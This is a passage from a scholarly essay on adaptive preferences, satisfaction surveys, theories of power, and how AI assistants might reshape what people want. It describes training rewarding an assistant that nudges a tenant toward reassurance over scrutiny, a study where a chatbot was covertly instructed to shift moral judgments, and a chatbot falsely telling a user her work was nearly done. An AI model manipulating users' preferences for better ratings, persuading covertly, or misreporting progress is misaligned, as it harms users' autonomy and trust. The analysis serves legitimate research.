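Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, doubts that the standard examples involve changed wants. Baber treats a preference as a disposition. A person prefers x to y if they would choose x over y after deliberating with all the relevant information, even if they don't crave x or have never heard of it. On this account, a student who takes Spanish but would have taken Sanskrit if she had known it existed prefers Sanskrit. Likewise, the fox preferred the grapes all along, because it would have jumped for them at any time if they had been within reach.

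Baber ranks Vasanti's options, from best to worst, as follows:

1. A home and no beatings
2. A home and occasional beatings
3. No home and no beatings

Vasanti reasonably believed that she could not have a home without beatings, so she chose the better of her two remaining options. She left her husband when her family, contrary to custom, took her back, which changed her options but not how she ranked them. Baber reads the Andhra Pradesh case in the same way, arguing that the programme taught the women that they could get clean water, which they had preferred all along. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* makes a related argument against counting forced trade-offs as adaptive preferences. It discusses a mother who knows that child marriage is harmful but lets her ten-year-old daughter marry because she can't feed her.

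Baber contrasts Vasanti, who left when she had the chance, with hostages in a 1973 bank robbery in Stockholm who became attached to their captors and did not want to be rescued. One of them begged the prime minister to let her leave with the robbers, and later said that in such a situation all your values change. Baber accepts that wants sometimes change in this way but thinks it is rare.

Baber's account also explains why getting what you want is better than getting used to going without it. A dieter who no longer craves cheese would still be better off with a treatment that allowed cheese without weight gain. A utilitarian can therefore object to a loss that people have stopped minding, as long as they would choose to undo it if they were well informed and had the chance.

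But some of Baber's evidence can be read another way. The share of Nigerian women who said a husband could be justified in beating his wife fell from 44% in 2003 to 21% in 2013. Baber suggests that many women had been reporting the local rules, not their own values, and that education taught them to tell the two apart. The figures are equally consistent with women accepting the rules and later changing their minds. Baber's definition also counts fewer preferences as changed than everyday usage would. If someone would choose differently with better information, Baber says they lacked information, even if they sincerely wanted nothing else beforehand.

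In 2017 the philosopher Dale Dorsey argued that when an adaptive preference deserves less weight, the reason is something other than the adaptation. Vasanti, for example, was wrong about her family, and a preference based on that error would be equally doubtful if she had held it since childhood and never adapted to anything. On this view, anyone who argues that contentment under AI is bad evidence has to identify a defect such as ignorance or deception, not just show that people adjusted to their circumstances.

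Ben Colburn defended Elster's suspicion in 2011. He argues that an adaptive preference has a covert cause, one that the person could not recognise while still holding the preference in the same way. The fox can't keep despising the grapes if it admits that it does so only because they hang too high. Colburn argues that such preferences are not autonomous, because the person has not decided on them. The objection does not apply to character planning, because planners know why they changed. Colburn thus identifies a defect that comes from the adaptation itself, whether or not Dorsey is right about other defects.

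Colburn's account also suggests a practical check: someone could tell the official that her interest in deciding claims faded because she had no hope of doing it again. If her interest returns, its loss probably depended on her not knowing the cause. If it doesn't, she may have had other reasons for losing interest, or she may not believe the explanation.

### People who never had the want

A woman of 30 who has consulted an AI adviser about every important choice since childhood might never have wanted to decide alone. Unlike the fox, she would have had no want to give up. The concept can still cover her, because Elster speaks of adaptive preference "formation" as well as "change". But it is much harder to apply, because nobody can compare her present wants with earlier ones. Nussbaum met women in a similar position, who had no electricity, teachers or buses and did not think this bad, "that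 being the only way that they had known" (quoted in Terlazzo).

The woman's preference may pass Colburn's check. She might cheerfully agree that she likes having an adviser because she grew up with one, just as people like the food they ate as children.

Under Baber's definition, she might, without knowing it, prefer to decide alone, like the student who had never heard of Sanskrit. But it is unclear what she would choose with all the relevant information, because her choice would depend on how much she had practised deciding alone. She has never practised and would probably do it badly, so she could sensibly keep the adviser. If she had practised since childhood, she might sensibly do without it.

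Khader's definition can apply to someone who never wanted anything different, but applying it here means judging whether constant reliance on an adviser is incompatible with basic flourishing. That is hard to judge, because many people rely heavily on doctors, spouses or priests and seem to live well. Terlazzo's *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (2018) adds that the same adaptive preference can be objectionable for its holder from one point in time and unobjectionable from another. This woman has had an adviser for her whole adult life, so she has no earlier adult perspective without one from which to object.

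Breakey gives a reason to doubt that people could ever be content with very little control. People adapt to many grim circumstances, but widespread powerlessness tends to produce a miserable state of learned helplessness. Breakey takes this as a hint that control over some parts of life is a basic need. If so, a population without influence would be visibly unhappy, making the loss easier to detect. But learned helplessness comes from finding that nothing one does makes things better. A person whose AI adviser arranges good housing, good health care and pleasant work might never have that experience, even with no influence over how the country is run. Breakey's argument is more persuasive for control over daily life than for influence over institutions.

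### Preference inversion

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, propose a model of how dependence on AI could come to feel like a preference. People who hand tasks to AI get less practice, and their skills weaken without their noticing. Beyond a "surrender threshold", taking a task back becomes much harder. The final stage, "preference inversion", requires three conditions at once: the person prefers to keep delegating, can no longer do the task unaided to a set standard, and discounts or denies the loss. In this model, a person who prefers to delegate but keeps the skill, or knows what they have given up, is delegating rationally.

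Recovery is harder after preference inversion than after sour grapes. The fox can still eat the grapes once they come within reach, but people who have lost a skill can't use it straight away when the chance returns, so they may turn the chance down even if their values have not changed. Margondai and colleagues accept that relearning is usually faster than learning for the first time, but it still takes time. Their description of a person who can "no longer" do the task also fits someone who lost a skill better than it fits the woman who never had one.

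Margondai and colleagues warn that a whole population in this state might not want to regain what it had lost, which would turn a design problem into a political one. This warning goes well beyond their model, which is about individual skills. A person could forget how to plan a route or write a letter and still care a lot about having a vote.

The model is theoretical, and Margondai and colleagues say it needs testing. If it is right, people's unaided performance should hold up as they delegate more, until they reach a threshold and it drops sharply. If skills simply decay, performance should decline fairly steadily, a result that could prove the model wrong. Researchers would have to follow individuals, because people who reach their thresholds at different times could produce a smooth decline on average. A sharp drop would support the threshold, but to support preference inversion, researchers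 would also need to show that people who had lost the skill preferred to go on without it and played down the loss.

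## What satisfaction surveys and approval ratings can miss

Governments usually find out whether people are content by asking them. Among rich countries with an official framework for measuring well-being, 85% include life satisfaction. A typical question is "How satisfied are you with your life, all things considered?", with answers from 0 to 10. Another version shows a ladder that runs from the worst possible life at the bottom to "the best possible life for you" at the top. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) lists many variants, including questions about how happy people are or how satisfied they feel "these days".

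None of these questions mentions influence. Respondents must decide which parts of life matter and what to compare them with. Losing influence lowers their answer only if they think of it, mind it and use the scale as before.

### Why an answer can stay level

Suppose the official who used to decide benefit claims rated her life at 7 before an AI system took over the decisions, and rates it at 7 again two years later. She may have felt worse for a while and then recovered, which is called hedonic adaptation. Or she may have reinterpreted the scale, which is called rescaling. In that case she still feels worse, but responsible work no longer seems possible for her, so the top of the ladder now stands for a more modest life and she places herself as high as before. She may also be comparing herself with a new group. If her friends have lost their responsible jobs too, she is doing no worse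 than the people around her.

Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, express the difference between adaptation and rescaling in two formulas, given here in simplified notation:

Adaptation: R = f(h(c, a))

Rescaling: R = f(h(c), a)

R is the rating a person reports, h is how satisfied they feel, c is their circumstances and a is their aspirations. The function f turns a feeling into a number. Lower aspirations make the official feel better under adaptation, but change only the number she gives under rescaling. A new comparison group could have either effect, since other people's lives can affect both how she feels and what she thinks is possible.

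Both formulas can produce the same ratings, and Prati and Senik write that no study has definitively distinguished between them. They think both processes probably occur. Under adaptation the loss has at least stopped hurting, while under rescaling it still hurts and the survey doesn't record the hurt.

### How far people recover

The most famous study of adaptation, *Lottery winners and accident victims* (1978), by the psychologist Philip Brickman and colleagues, compared 22 major lottery winners, 22 people who had not won and 29 people paralysed in accidents. On a happiness scale from 0 to 5, the winners averaged 4.0, the comparison group 3.8 and the accident victims 3.0. In *Does Happiness Adapt?* (2007), Oswald and Powdthavee point out that the accident victims were significantly less happy than the comparison group, while the winners' small advantage could be due to chance. Many writers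 still cite the 1978 study as proof that paralysed people end up as happy as everyone else. Its samples were small, and the researchers had no ratings from before the accidents or the wins.

Later researchers used panel surveys, which interview the same people year after year. Oswald and Powdthavee studied people in a British panel who had become too disabled to work. On a life satisfaction scale from 1 to 7, people who never reported a disability averaged about 5.3, and the 129 who reported one every year averaged about 4.3. To measure adaptation, Oswald and Powdthavee tested whether disability lowered satisfaction less among people who had been disabled for longer. They estimated that people recovered about 50% of the initial drop after a moderate disability and about 30% after a severe one.

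The psychologist Richard Lucas used the same British and German surveys and found almost no adaptation to disability. Oswald and Powdthavee suspect that the results differ because of the statistical methods. They compared each person's answers only with that person's answers at other times, while Lucas also used differences between people. The size of the recovery is still in doubt, but neither analysis found a full recovery.

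People adapt to some events much better than to others. *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (Clark, Diener and colleagues, 2008) found that people in Germany tended to return to their earlier satisfaction after marriage, divorce and the death of a spouse, but that unemployed men showed little sign of doing so. *The long-lasting impact of unemployment on life satisfaction* (Richter, Brähler and colleagues, 2020) reached a similar conclusion from 20 years of data on East Germans.

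These results suggest that if AI put large numbers of people out of work, surveys would show the effect for years. But the people in these studies lost their jobs while most of their neighbours kept theirs. Harrison (2025), in *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox*, notes that unemployment may carry less stigma where it is common, and that unemployed people there have more company. Being out of work might therefore hurt much less in a society where hardly anybody had a job.

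Some recovery does seem to be a real change in feeling. Oswald and Powdthavee mention a 2005 study in which kidney patients on dialysis repeatedly reported their mood during daily life. The researchers found little evidence that the patients were less happy than healthy people. A question about current mood leaves less room for rescaling than a question about the best possible life. Teschl et al. discuss the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's proposal to measure happiness from such moments. This would still measure only feeling, and a person can be in a good mood all day without having a say in anything.

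### Checking whether the scale has moved

In Ukraine, average ratings on the ladder were the same in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as in 2018. Prati and Senik doubt that Ukrainians were as satisfied during the war as before it. In 2023, respondents also rated where they had stood five years earlier, and Prati and Senik used these answers to check for rescaling.

The reasoning is that people rate both the present and the past on the scale they use today. Suppose someone gave a 5 in 2018 and gives a 5 again in 2023, but now remembers 2018 as a 7. On the same scale, 2023 is two points below 2018, so the person's satisfaction has fallen although the reported number has not. Applied to the real averages, the method gives a fall of almost two points on the 2018 scale. It also changes the picture of the pandemic in Germany, where a panel gave higher ratings in 2020 than in previous years but,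 looking back in 2022, remembered 2020 as clearly worse.

The method depends on memory. Prati and Senik allow for a small, constant error in recall. To estimate it, they asked roughly 1,650 Americans to rate their lives and, two weeks later, to recall how satisfied they had been. The recalled ratings were 0.12 points lower on average. A more basic objection comes from the economist Richard Easterlin, who thought that people asked about past happiness recall their past circumstances and judge them by what they want now. If Easterlin is right, people who had stopped wanting influence would not rate their past happiness higher for having had more influence then, even if they had enjoyed it at the time. The method also doesn't work for people who never lived under the earlier arrangements.

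Harrison's approach doesn't rely on people's memories. If the best possible life improves while the worst stays the same, each step on the ladder represents a larger difference in satisfaction, so an event that affects people as much as ever should change their ratings by fewer steps. Harrison tested this on unemployment, the death of a spouse and three changes in relationships, using about 650,000 observations from Germany between 1991 and 2022. The average effect of these events on ratings fell by about 35%. Stricter ratings may therefore have hidden a rise in satisfaction, although the events themselves may also have become easier to bear.

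The same logic could help detect a hidden loss. If people came to expect less of the best possible life, each step on the scale would represent a smaller difference in quality of life, so losing a spouse or a job should lower ratings by more steps than it used to.

### People in worse health who report less illness

Amartya Sen's best-known evidence against relying on self-reports comes from health surveys. In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, researchers surveyed widows and widowers near Calcutta. Of the widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in indifferent health. Only 2.5% of the widows said so, although Sen argued that widows were particularly deprived and tended to have worse health and nutrition.

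Sen later compared Indian states and found that people in Kerala lived longest but reported the most illness, while people in Bihar lived much shorter lives and reported far less. His explanation was that Kerala had more schools and clinics, so its people knew more about disease and expected treatment. Someone in Bihar with a chronic cough may not have known that it was a treatable illness, which is a lack of information rather than an adaptive preference.

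In 2009, S. V. Subramanian and colleagues tested the argument using data on individual Indians. They found that people with less education generally reported worse health, as one would expect if the reports were fairly accurate. Self-reports therefore have some value, even in poor countries, but they can be badly misleading when groups differ in what they know and expect. Complaints about government could mislead in the same way. People in a region where nobody had ever won an appeal against an automated decision might report fewer wrong decisions than people in a region with good lawyers.

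### Felt control and actual influence

Other research suggests that people do feel worse when they lack control. In 1976 the psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin published an experiment with 91 residents of a nursing home in Connecticut. On one floor, the administrator gave a talk stressing residents' responsibility for themselves, and they could choose a plant to look after and decide which night to watch a film. On another floor, the talk stressed the staff's responsibility, nurses watered the plants, and the staff assigned the film night. After three weeks, 93% of the first group had improved on a combined measure, against 21% of the second. After 18 months, 7 of the 47 residents in the first group had died, compared with 13 of the 44 in the second.

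The experiment is weaker than its fame suggests. Langer and Rodin assigned whole floors rather than individuals to the two conditions, so any other difference between the floors could have affected the results. In 1978 they also had to correct their statistics on deaths, and the difference in death rates between the groups was no longer statistically significant by the usual standard.

In a similar experiment, the psychologist Richard Schulz let some residents of a retirement home decide when students would visit them. They did better than residents who had unpredictable visits or none, but so did residents who were only told in advance when a visit was coming. Being able to predict the visits may therefore have helped as much as controlling them. Both groups that had benefited declined sharply after the visits ended.

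Much larger international surveys also link satisfaction with a sense of choice. The World Values Survey asks people how much freedom of choice and control they feel they have over the way their lives turn out. The economist Paolo Verme found in 2009 that answers to this question predicted life satisfaction better than health, income, employment or marriage. A year earlier, Ronald Inglehart and colleagues had reported that happiness rose between 1981 and 2007 in 45 of the 52 countries with enough data, and rose most where people's sense of free choice had grown. The link may exist partly because cheerful people give higher answers to every question. Even so, satisfaction surveys would probably show some effect if people lost all sense of control over their lives.

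People can feel in control without having much influence. Choosing a plant and a film night gave the nursing-home residents almost no power over how the home was run. In the 2019 World Happiness Report, Uzbekistan ranked first in the world for satisfaction with people's freedom to choose what they do with their lives. Freedom House, which rates countries on political rights and civil liberties, placed it among the least free. Some Uzbeks may have been afraid to answer honestly. Others may have been thinking of family, work and religion, where they did have choices, rather than of a government they could not vote out. People under AI-run institutions might likewise have plenty of choice in their private lives and truthfully report that they feel free.

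### Approval of AI assistants

Companies that run AI assistants collect a much quicker satisfaction report by letting users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The study of Claude by Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, lets us compare these ratings with signs of harm. They analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A screening program set aside irrelevant ones, such as purely technical exchanges, and another AI model graded the rest for situational disempowerment potential, from none to severe. When humans also graded a set of conversations, over 95% of the model's grades were within one level of theirs.

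The researchers graded the potential for disempowerment because a transcript rarely shows what a person truly values. They also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. To study approval, they used a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated.

| Type of disempowerment | Example of severe potential | Conversations with signs of actual harm | Approval where harm had occurred |
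|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | The assistant confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.048% | Above average |
| Value judgments that are not the user's own | The user trusts only the assistant's moral verdicts | None found | Well below average |
| Actions out of line with the user's values | The user hands over decisions in many parts of life | 0.018% | Well below average |

Severe potential for disempowerment was rare. The most common form, potential for false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But at 100 million conversations a day, a figure Sharma and colleagues use for illustration, that would be about 76,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any type was concentrated in personal subjects. It appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software.

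Users approved of conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment at above-average rates for all three types. Most of these conversations contained no sign of harm, so the higher approval doesn't mean that users liked being harmed. Someone who asks for help with a difficult message to a sister, and gets a good one, may have every reason to be pleased.

In the cases of actual harm, users who had adopted false beliefs had acted on them by ending relationships, filing documents or moving home, and most still held the beliefs. Their approval was higher than average, presumably because they thought the assistant had helped them see the truth. But approval was low in cases like the AI-written messages to partners and relatives, which users often regretted at once. Approval was therefore a fair guide to harm only when people recognised the harm.

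Part of this contrast comes from how the researchers identified harm. They counted expressions of regret as a sign that an action had gone against a user's values, so people were bound to regret many of the actions they found. The study can't show what share of all people who send AI-written messages regret it. Users who feel regret may never return to tell the assistant, so the true rates of harm are probably higher than those in the table.

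Sharma and colleagues looked at conversations one at a time and could not follow a user over months. People also choose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released new models. The researchers could not explain the rise. The models may have contributed, or users may have grown more willing to confide in the assistant. As the models made fewer simple mistakes, people may also have sent less feedback about them, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of those rated.

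The study also measures situational disempowerment, which is narrower than a loss of influence. Sharma and colleagues write that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much of it. A voter might understand the world correctly and act on her own values, yet live under institutions that she and her fellow citizens can no longer change.

### Feeling more capable

Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, asked people directly about this wider kind of power. In 2025 they studied 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore, nearly all of whom used chatbots every day. Participants recorded examples of their use, and researchers then interviewed them for about two hours in their homes and offices. Google funded the research.

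Most participants said AI had made them more able to shape their lives. One woman in Singapore said it had won her higher pay and more respect from male colleagues. Such gains mattered more to people than chatbots' mistakes. An American business owner asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors, and it repeatedly told her the work was nearly done. Ten hours before the meeting, the chatbot failed, and she had to do the work herself. She kept using it because she felt AI had taken her from 60% of her potential to over 80%.

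People with unstable lives and little support tended to report the largest gains. A young Singaporean who had always felt in control of his life reported none. The interviews can't show whether this is because people with the least help had the most to gain from a chatbot or because they were more ready to feel empowered by anything that reassured them.

Few participants felt more powerful as citizens or thought that AI helped them influence the labour market, the government or the technology itself. A German actor and care worker described "a feeling of powerlessness" about AI's effects on society and said, "I can't stop it." Many people thus felt more capable in their own lives but no more able, or even less able, to change the world around them. A single question about satisfaction or control could have missed this difference, which people described readily in a long interview.

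The participants were a small group of enthusiastic early users, most of whom were working with chatbots before AI agents were common. Beacock and colleagues accept that some of the gains may have been illusory, or may have come with a loss of skills people would need later. One participant noticed that he wanted to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and told himself he was "getting dumb".

### Telling real gains from adapted reports

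To find out whether the Singaporean woman's gains were real, researchers would need to check her account against other evidence, such as how her pay and promotions compare with those of similar colleagues who didn't use AI, and how well she writes and argues without it. A stronger study would randomly give some people access to an assistant and follow everyone for several years. Sharma and colleagues call for trials of this kind, along with interviews and records that cover many conversations with the same user. If people with the assistant felt more capable but did no better at work and did worse on tests without it, their reports would be misleading.

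A trial like this can't measure a change that affects everyone, because the comparison group would live under the same AI-run institutions. Researchers could partly address this by studying local governments that adopt AI at different times. They could ask residents before and after adoption how much say they have at home, at work and in local decisions. In the later survey, they could also ask residents to rate their earlier say by their current standards. They could then compare the answers with records of how often an objection or appeal changed a decision.

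Suppose successful appeals fell by half after a city adopted AI, but residents surveyed still felt they had as much say as before. The survey would have missed a loss of influence, unless the new system was making fewer mistakes and giving people less to appeal against. An independent audit of a sample of decisions could test that. If the loss was real, researchers could show residents the records and ask again. Residents who then objected had probably not known about the loss. Those who still didn't mind might have adapted to having less influence, or they might have decided that good decisions mattered more, and researchers could not tell which from the ratings alone.

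## Power that works by shaping what people want

Residents who don't mind losing their appeals may have adapted by themselves, but someone may also have shaped what they want. *Power* (Lukes, 2005) treats shaping what people want as the most effective form of power, because it leaves no visible dispute. The book's central essay dates from 1974, when American political scientists disagreed about how to find out who runs a city.

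### Three dimensions of power

Suppose a company sells a city an AI system that allocates public housing. A panel of citizens who could overturn the system's decisions would cost the company money, so the company would rather the city not have one. It could prevent the panel in three ways.

| Dimension of power | How the company avoids the panel | What an observer sees |
|---|---|---|
| First | The council votes on a panel, and the company's lobbying defeats it | An open dispute with a winner |
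| Second | The company's allies keep the proposal off the council's agenda | Complaints, but no vote |
| Third | The company's publicity persuades residents that software should have the last word | No vote and no complaints |

The political scientist Robert Dahl studied the first dimension in New Haven, Connecticut, by recording whose proposals succeeded. Different people won on different issues, so Dahl concluded that no single elite ran the city. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied in the 1960s that this method misses issues that never come to a vote. But they still looked for grievances, and where they found none, they presumed that people agreed with the status quo. Lukes objects that power can also "prevent people, to whatever degree, from having grievances" by shaping their beliefs and desires until they see their position as natural or even value it.

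Lukes's most detailed example comes from Matthew Crenson's 1971 study of air pollution. East Chicago and Gary, neighbouring cities in Indiana, had similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago, which had several steel companies, acted on pollution in 1949. Gary, which US Steel had built and still dominated, did not act until 1962. The company rarely argued against controls. Its executives agreed that pollution was terrible but did nothing, and its reputation for power was enough to keep people from raising the issue. Interviews with political leaders in 51 cities supported this account, although most of the correlations were weak. Lukes places the study on the border between the second and third dimensions of power. It seems closer to the second, since people in Gary may have wanted clean air all along and seen no point in asking for it.

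By 2005 Lukes thought the original essay had been wrong to define exercising power over someone as affecting them against their interests. Lukes now describes power as a capacity, which its holder may never use and which can also serve other people's interests, so domination is only one kind of power. The essay had also assumed that each party has a single set of interests, but most people have several that conflict. For example, a tenant may want housing decisions made quickly and also want a say in them. The third edition of *Power* (2021) adds two chapters, including one on domination and consent.

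### Interests that nobody voices

If none of the city's residents want a panel, it is hard to say what the company has taken from them. Lukes answers that the company has worked against their real interests, which are what they would choose if they were free of its power. The residents would have to make this choice themselves, for example through democratic participation.

People may never get the chance to choose under such conditions, so Lukes looks for indirect evidence. Researchers can watch what people do when rulers relax control, as Czechoslovakia's did in 1968, or when people get a chance to escape. In India, many Dalits, then known as Untouchables, converted to religions that preached equality, and B. R. Ambedkar led a mass conversion to Buddhism in 1956. These conversions are evidence against the assumption, often made by outsiders, that low-caste Indians accepted the caste system.

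In 1981 Ted Benton objected that this method still leaves the decision to the observer, who has to judge what people would want under conditions that don't exist and choose which imaginary conditions count. If the company stopped advertising its system and residents then asked for a panel, a campaign group might have given them the idea. And if their whole upbringing had been different, it is unclear whether they would be the same people. Nelson Polsby, a colleague of Dahl's, had already complained that such theories let an analyst accuse people of "false class consciousness" whenever they disagree with the analyst.

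Lukes accepts that the third dimension requires a standpoint outside the beliefs of the people concerned. In later chapters he concedes that there is no single correct list of real interests, and that what counts as one depends on what a researcher is trying to explain and has to justify. This makes the idea less presumptuous, but it also means that two researchers could study the same contented city and disagree about whether anyone dominates it, because one starts from material comfort and the other from self-government.

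### Private dissent

The political scientist James Scott doubted that the powerful often succeed in shaping what people want. In 1990 he argued that slaves, serfs and low-caste villagers mostly pretended to consent because open defiance was dangerous. Among themselves they voiced their real views in jokes, songs, rumours and hopes of revenge, which Scott called a "hidden transcript". Uprisings were fairly common and nearly always failed, so any rebels who misjudged their chances were too hopeful rather than too resigned.

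Scott's argument gives researchers a good reason to compare what residents say at a council meeting with what they say in private. But as Lukes points out, Scott's evidence comes mainly from openly brutal systems, and showing that some people pretend doesn't prove that nobody consents. A person can do both. Scott also believed that heavy coercion makes people less likely to believe in what they have to do, which implies that genuine acceptance is more likely under a gentle system. This makes it harder to use his argument to predict resistance to comfortable, AI-run institutions.

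Scott allowed that people may really accept their subordination in two special cases, when they can hope to rise and when they have nowhere to talk freely. The second case could become more relevant if people did most of their private talking through AI systems that an employer or government could monitor, because they might then have few places to discover that others shared their doubts.

### Power that nobody intends

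In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), John Stuart Mill argued that men deliberately shaped what women wanted. He wrote that men wanted a wife to be "not a forced slave but a willing one", and used the whole of women's education to make her so. Elster, who analysed sour grapes, thought it implausible that rulers could produce resignation on purpose. In his view, resignation may well be useful to rulers, but its usefulness doesn't explain why it exists unless some feedback mechanism links the two.

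Lukes sees no reason why rulers couldn't cultivate resignation deliberately, but he also thinks power doesn't require intention. A drug company that sells a dangerous medicine exercises power over its customers even if it doesn't know about the danger, provided it could have found out. Cigarette companies did not exercise this power before anyone suspected smoking was harmful. By this standard, a company whose AI system changes what users want exercises power over them even if it never checked for this effect, provided it could have discovered it.

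The French philosopher Michel Foucault shifted attention further from individual rulers. His best-known example is the Panopticon, a prison design in which guards in a central tower could watch any inmate at any time. Since inmates never know when someone is watching, they behave as if someone always is, and it hardly matters who sits in the tower. Foucault argued that schools, clinics and factories also train people to police themselves by standards of what is normal.

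Foucault suggests in his early writing on this theme that power is everywhere, and Lukes replies that this view makes it impossible to tell domination from ordinary upbringing. The philosopher Charles Taylor gives the example that people tend to like the food they ate as children, but it would be odd to say that their culture dominates them. Foucault later separated domination from other power relations, describing it as a state in which those relations are fixed and people have very little freedom. So even when no one intends to shape what people want, it is still necessary to say what those people have lost.

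### How a system can score well by changing wants

Training can supply the feedback mechanism that Elster asked for. A developer picks a measure of success, such as users' approval or the time they spend with the system, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The score depends on both what the system does and what users want, so the system can raise it by serving their wants better or by moving those wants toward something easier to serve. If behaviour that happens to change users' wants also raises later scores, training can reinforce it without anyone planning the change.

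Suppose a tenant wants a say in her city's housing policy and asks an AI assistant for help once a week for ten weeks. The assistant can explain the policy in enough detail for her to challenge it, or give her a short, reassuring summary. At first she rates explanations 6 out of 10 and summaries 4. But if she gets only summaries for three weeks, she comes to want only reassurance and rates summaries 9 from then on.

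| What the assistant does | Ratings, weeks 1–3 | Ratings, weeks 4–10 | Total | Total by her original wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains | 3 × 6 = 18 | 7 × 6 = 42 | 60 | 60 |
| Summarises | 3 × 4 = 12 | 7 × 9 = 63 | 75 | 40 |

Over ten weeks, summaries score 15 points more than explanations, although they are worth 20 points less by the tenant's original wants. Which scores higher depends on how many weeks are counted. Over *n* weeks, where *n* is at least 3, explanations earn 6*n* and summaries earn 12 + 9(*n* − 3), so summaries come out ahead only after the fifth week. An assistant that aimed only for the best rating this week would explain, because 6 is more than 4. But a company that tested both versions for ten weeks and kept the one with the higher total would choose the summariser, without anyone having checked what happened to the tenant's wants.

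The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that summaries change what she wants. It shows why a system could benefit from such a change, but not how often that happens.

### Whose preferences should count

In 2022, Micah Carroll and colleagues described this problem mathematically for recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts or products that people see. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) explains that these systems can gain an incentive to shift users toward preferences that are easier to satisfy.

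In 2024 Carroll and colleagues extended the analysis to AI systems in general. Models of systems that learn from rewards usually have a fixed rule for what counts as a reward. In their model, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, the person's current preferences are part of the situation, and the system's actions can change them. According to Kanwal and Tran's summary of the findings in *Constructive Alignment* (2026), systems that learn by imitating people favour the preferences people had early on, systems that learn from human feedback favour judgments made after the interaction, and systems built for engagement favour whatever people want at the moment.

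These choices change the result for the tenant. If her original wants count throughout, explanations score higher than summaries, 60 to 40. If her wants at the time count, summaries score higher, 75 to 60. Summaries also score higher, 90 to 60, if the wants she has at the end of each path count for all ten weeks. The right total can't be determined by mathematics alone.

Carroll and colleagues considered a cautious rule under which a system may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person could have. Doing nothing always passes this test, and Kanwal and Tran expect that the rule would often lead a system to do nothing. An assistant that followed the rule strictly might therefore be safe but almost useless.

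Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, including Carroll, proposed in 2024 that instead of trying to satisfy preferences, AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles and negotiated by the people affected. A housing assistant might then have to explain the policy as part of its role, whatever its ratings. This would remove the reward for changing one tenant's wants. But widespread use of AI could shape what the negotiators want before the negotiation starts.

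Developers can't avoid the problem by training on one set of preferences and never updating it. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) cites simulations in which a fixed model of people's preferences misled a system once those preferences had changed. Constant updating has the opposite risk, that a system's own goals become part of what its users want and it then appears to serve their wishes. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls this "preference laundering".

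In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026), Google researchers Denton, Davani and colleagues criticise training AI systems to satisfy users in the moment. They argue that this approach does not account for gradual harms, such as weaker skills and a loss of control over one's life, and they want systems to support long-term well-being. The tenant's case suggests that if developers looked further ahead but still measured success by satisfaction, they would strengthen the incentive to change what people want. Denton and colleagues recommend moving beyond preferences to support well-being, so developers need some other account of what is good for people.

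### Limits on how far AI may change preferences

Kanwal and Tran think AI will inevitably affect what people want, so they ask which changes it should be allowed to cause. They propose five limits:

- **Inner coherence:** the system should not set a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values against one another.
- **Reflective endorsement:** the person should still approve of what happened when looking back.
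- **Bounded influence:** the person's preferences should not end up too far from where they would otherwise have gone.
- **Epistemic integrity:** the system should not worsen factual mistakes that affect the person's preferences.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less certain the system is of what the person wants, the more it should keep the person's options open.

The tenant who gets summaries could pass most of these tests. She approves when she looks back, the summaries may be accurate, and her wants no longer conflict. The empowerment rule is weakest when the system is confident about a person's wants, and someone who has settled into contentment may give it every reason for confidence. Bounded influence therefore has to do most of the work. In simplified notation, it measures

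Δ(t) = d(θ(t), θ₀(t))

where θ(t) is the person's expected preferences at time t with the AI system, θ₀(t) is what they would be under some reference arrangement, and d is the distance between them. Kanwal and Tran cap both the total of these gaps and the gap at any one time. They intend the second cap to limit the speed of change, although as written it limits only how large the gap gets.

The size of the measured change depends heavily on the reference arrangement. Suppose the tenant's wish to take part drops from 8 to 3 on a 10-point scale, and would have stayed at 8 without the assistant. Compared with having no assistant, the gap is 5. If the developer instead compares her with neighbours who use similar assistants, and whose wish to take part has dropped to 4, the gap is only 1. The safety rule itself could therefore contain a shifted baseline. Kanwal and Tran leave the choice of reference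 open and acknowledge that it requires value judgments. They also accept that a reference without AI is unsuitable where people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. Their proposal is a framework that they have not tested on users.

### What experiments have measured

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot could change moral judgments for longer than a single conversation. In Hong Kong, 53 people rated the immorality of various acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. They discussed four of the cases with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and four with one that kept to non-moral topics. The persuasive chatbot lowered high ratings and raised low ones.

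When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 immediately afterwards and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 immediately afterwards and was 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings in the comparison cases did not change significantly. Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that participants didn't notice the persuasion.

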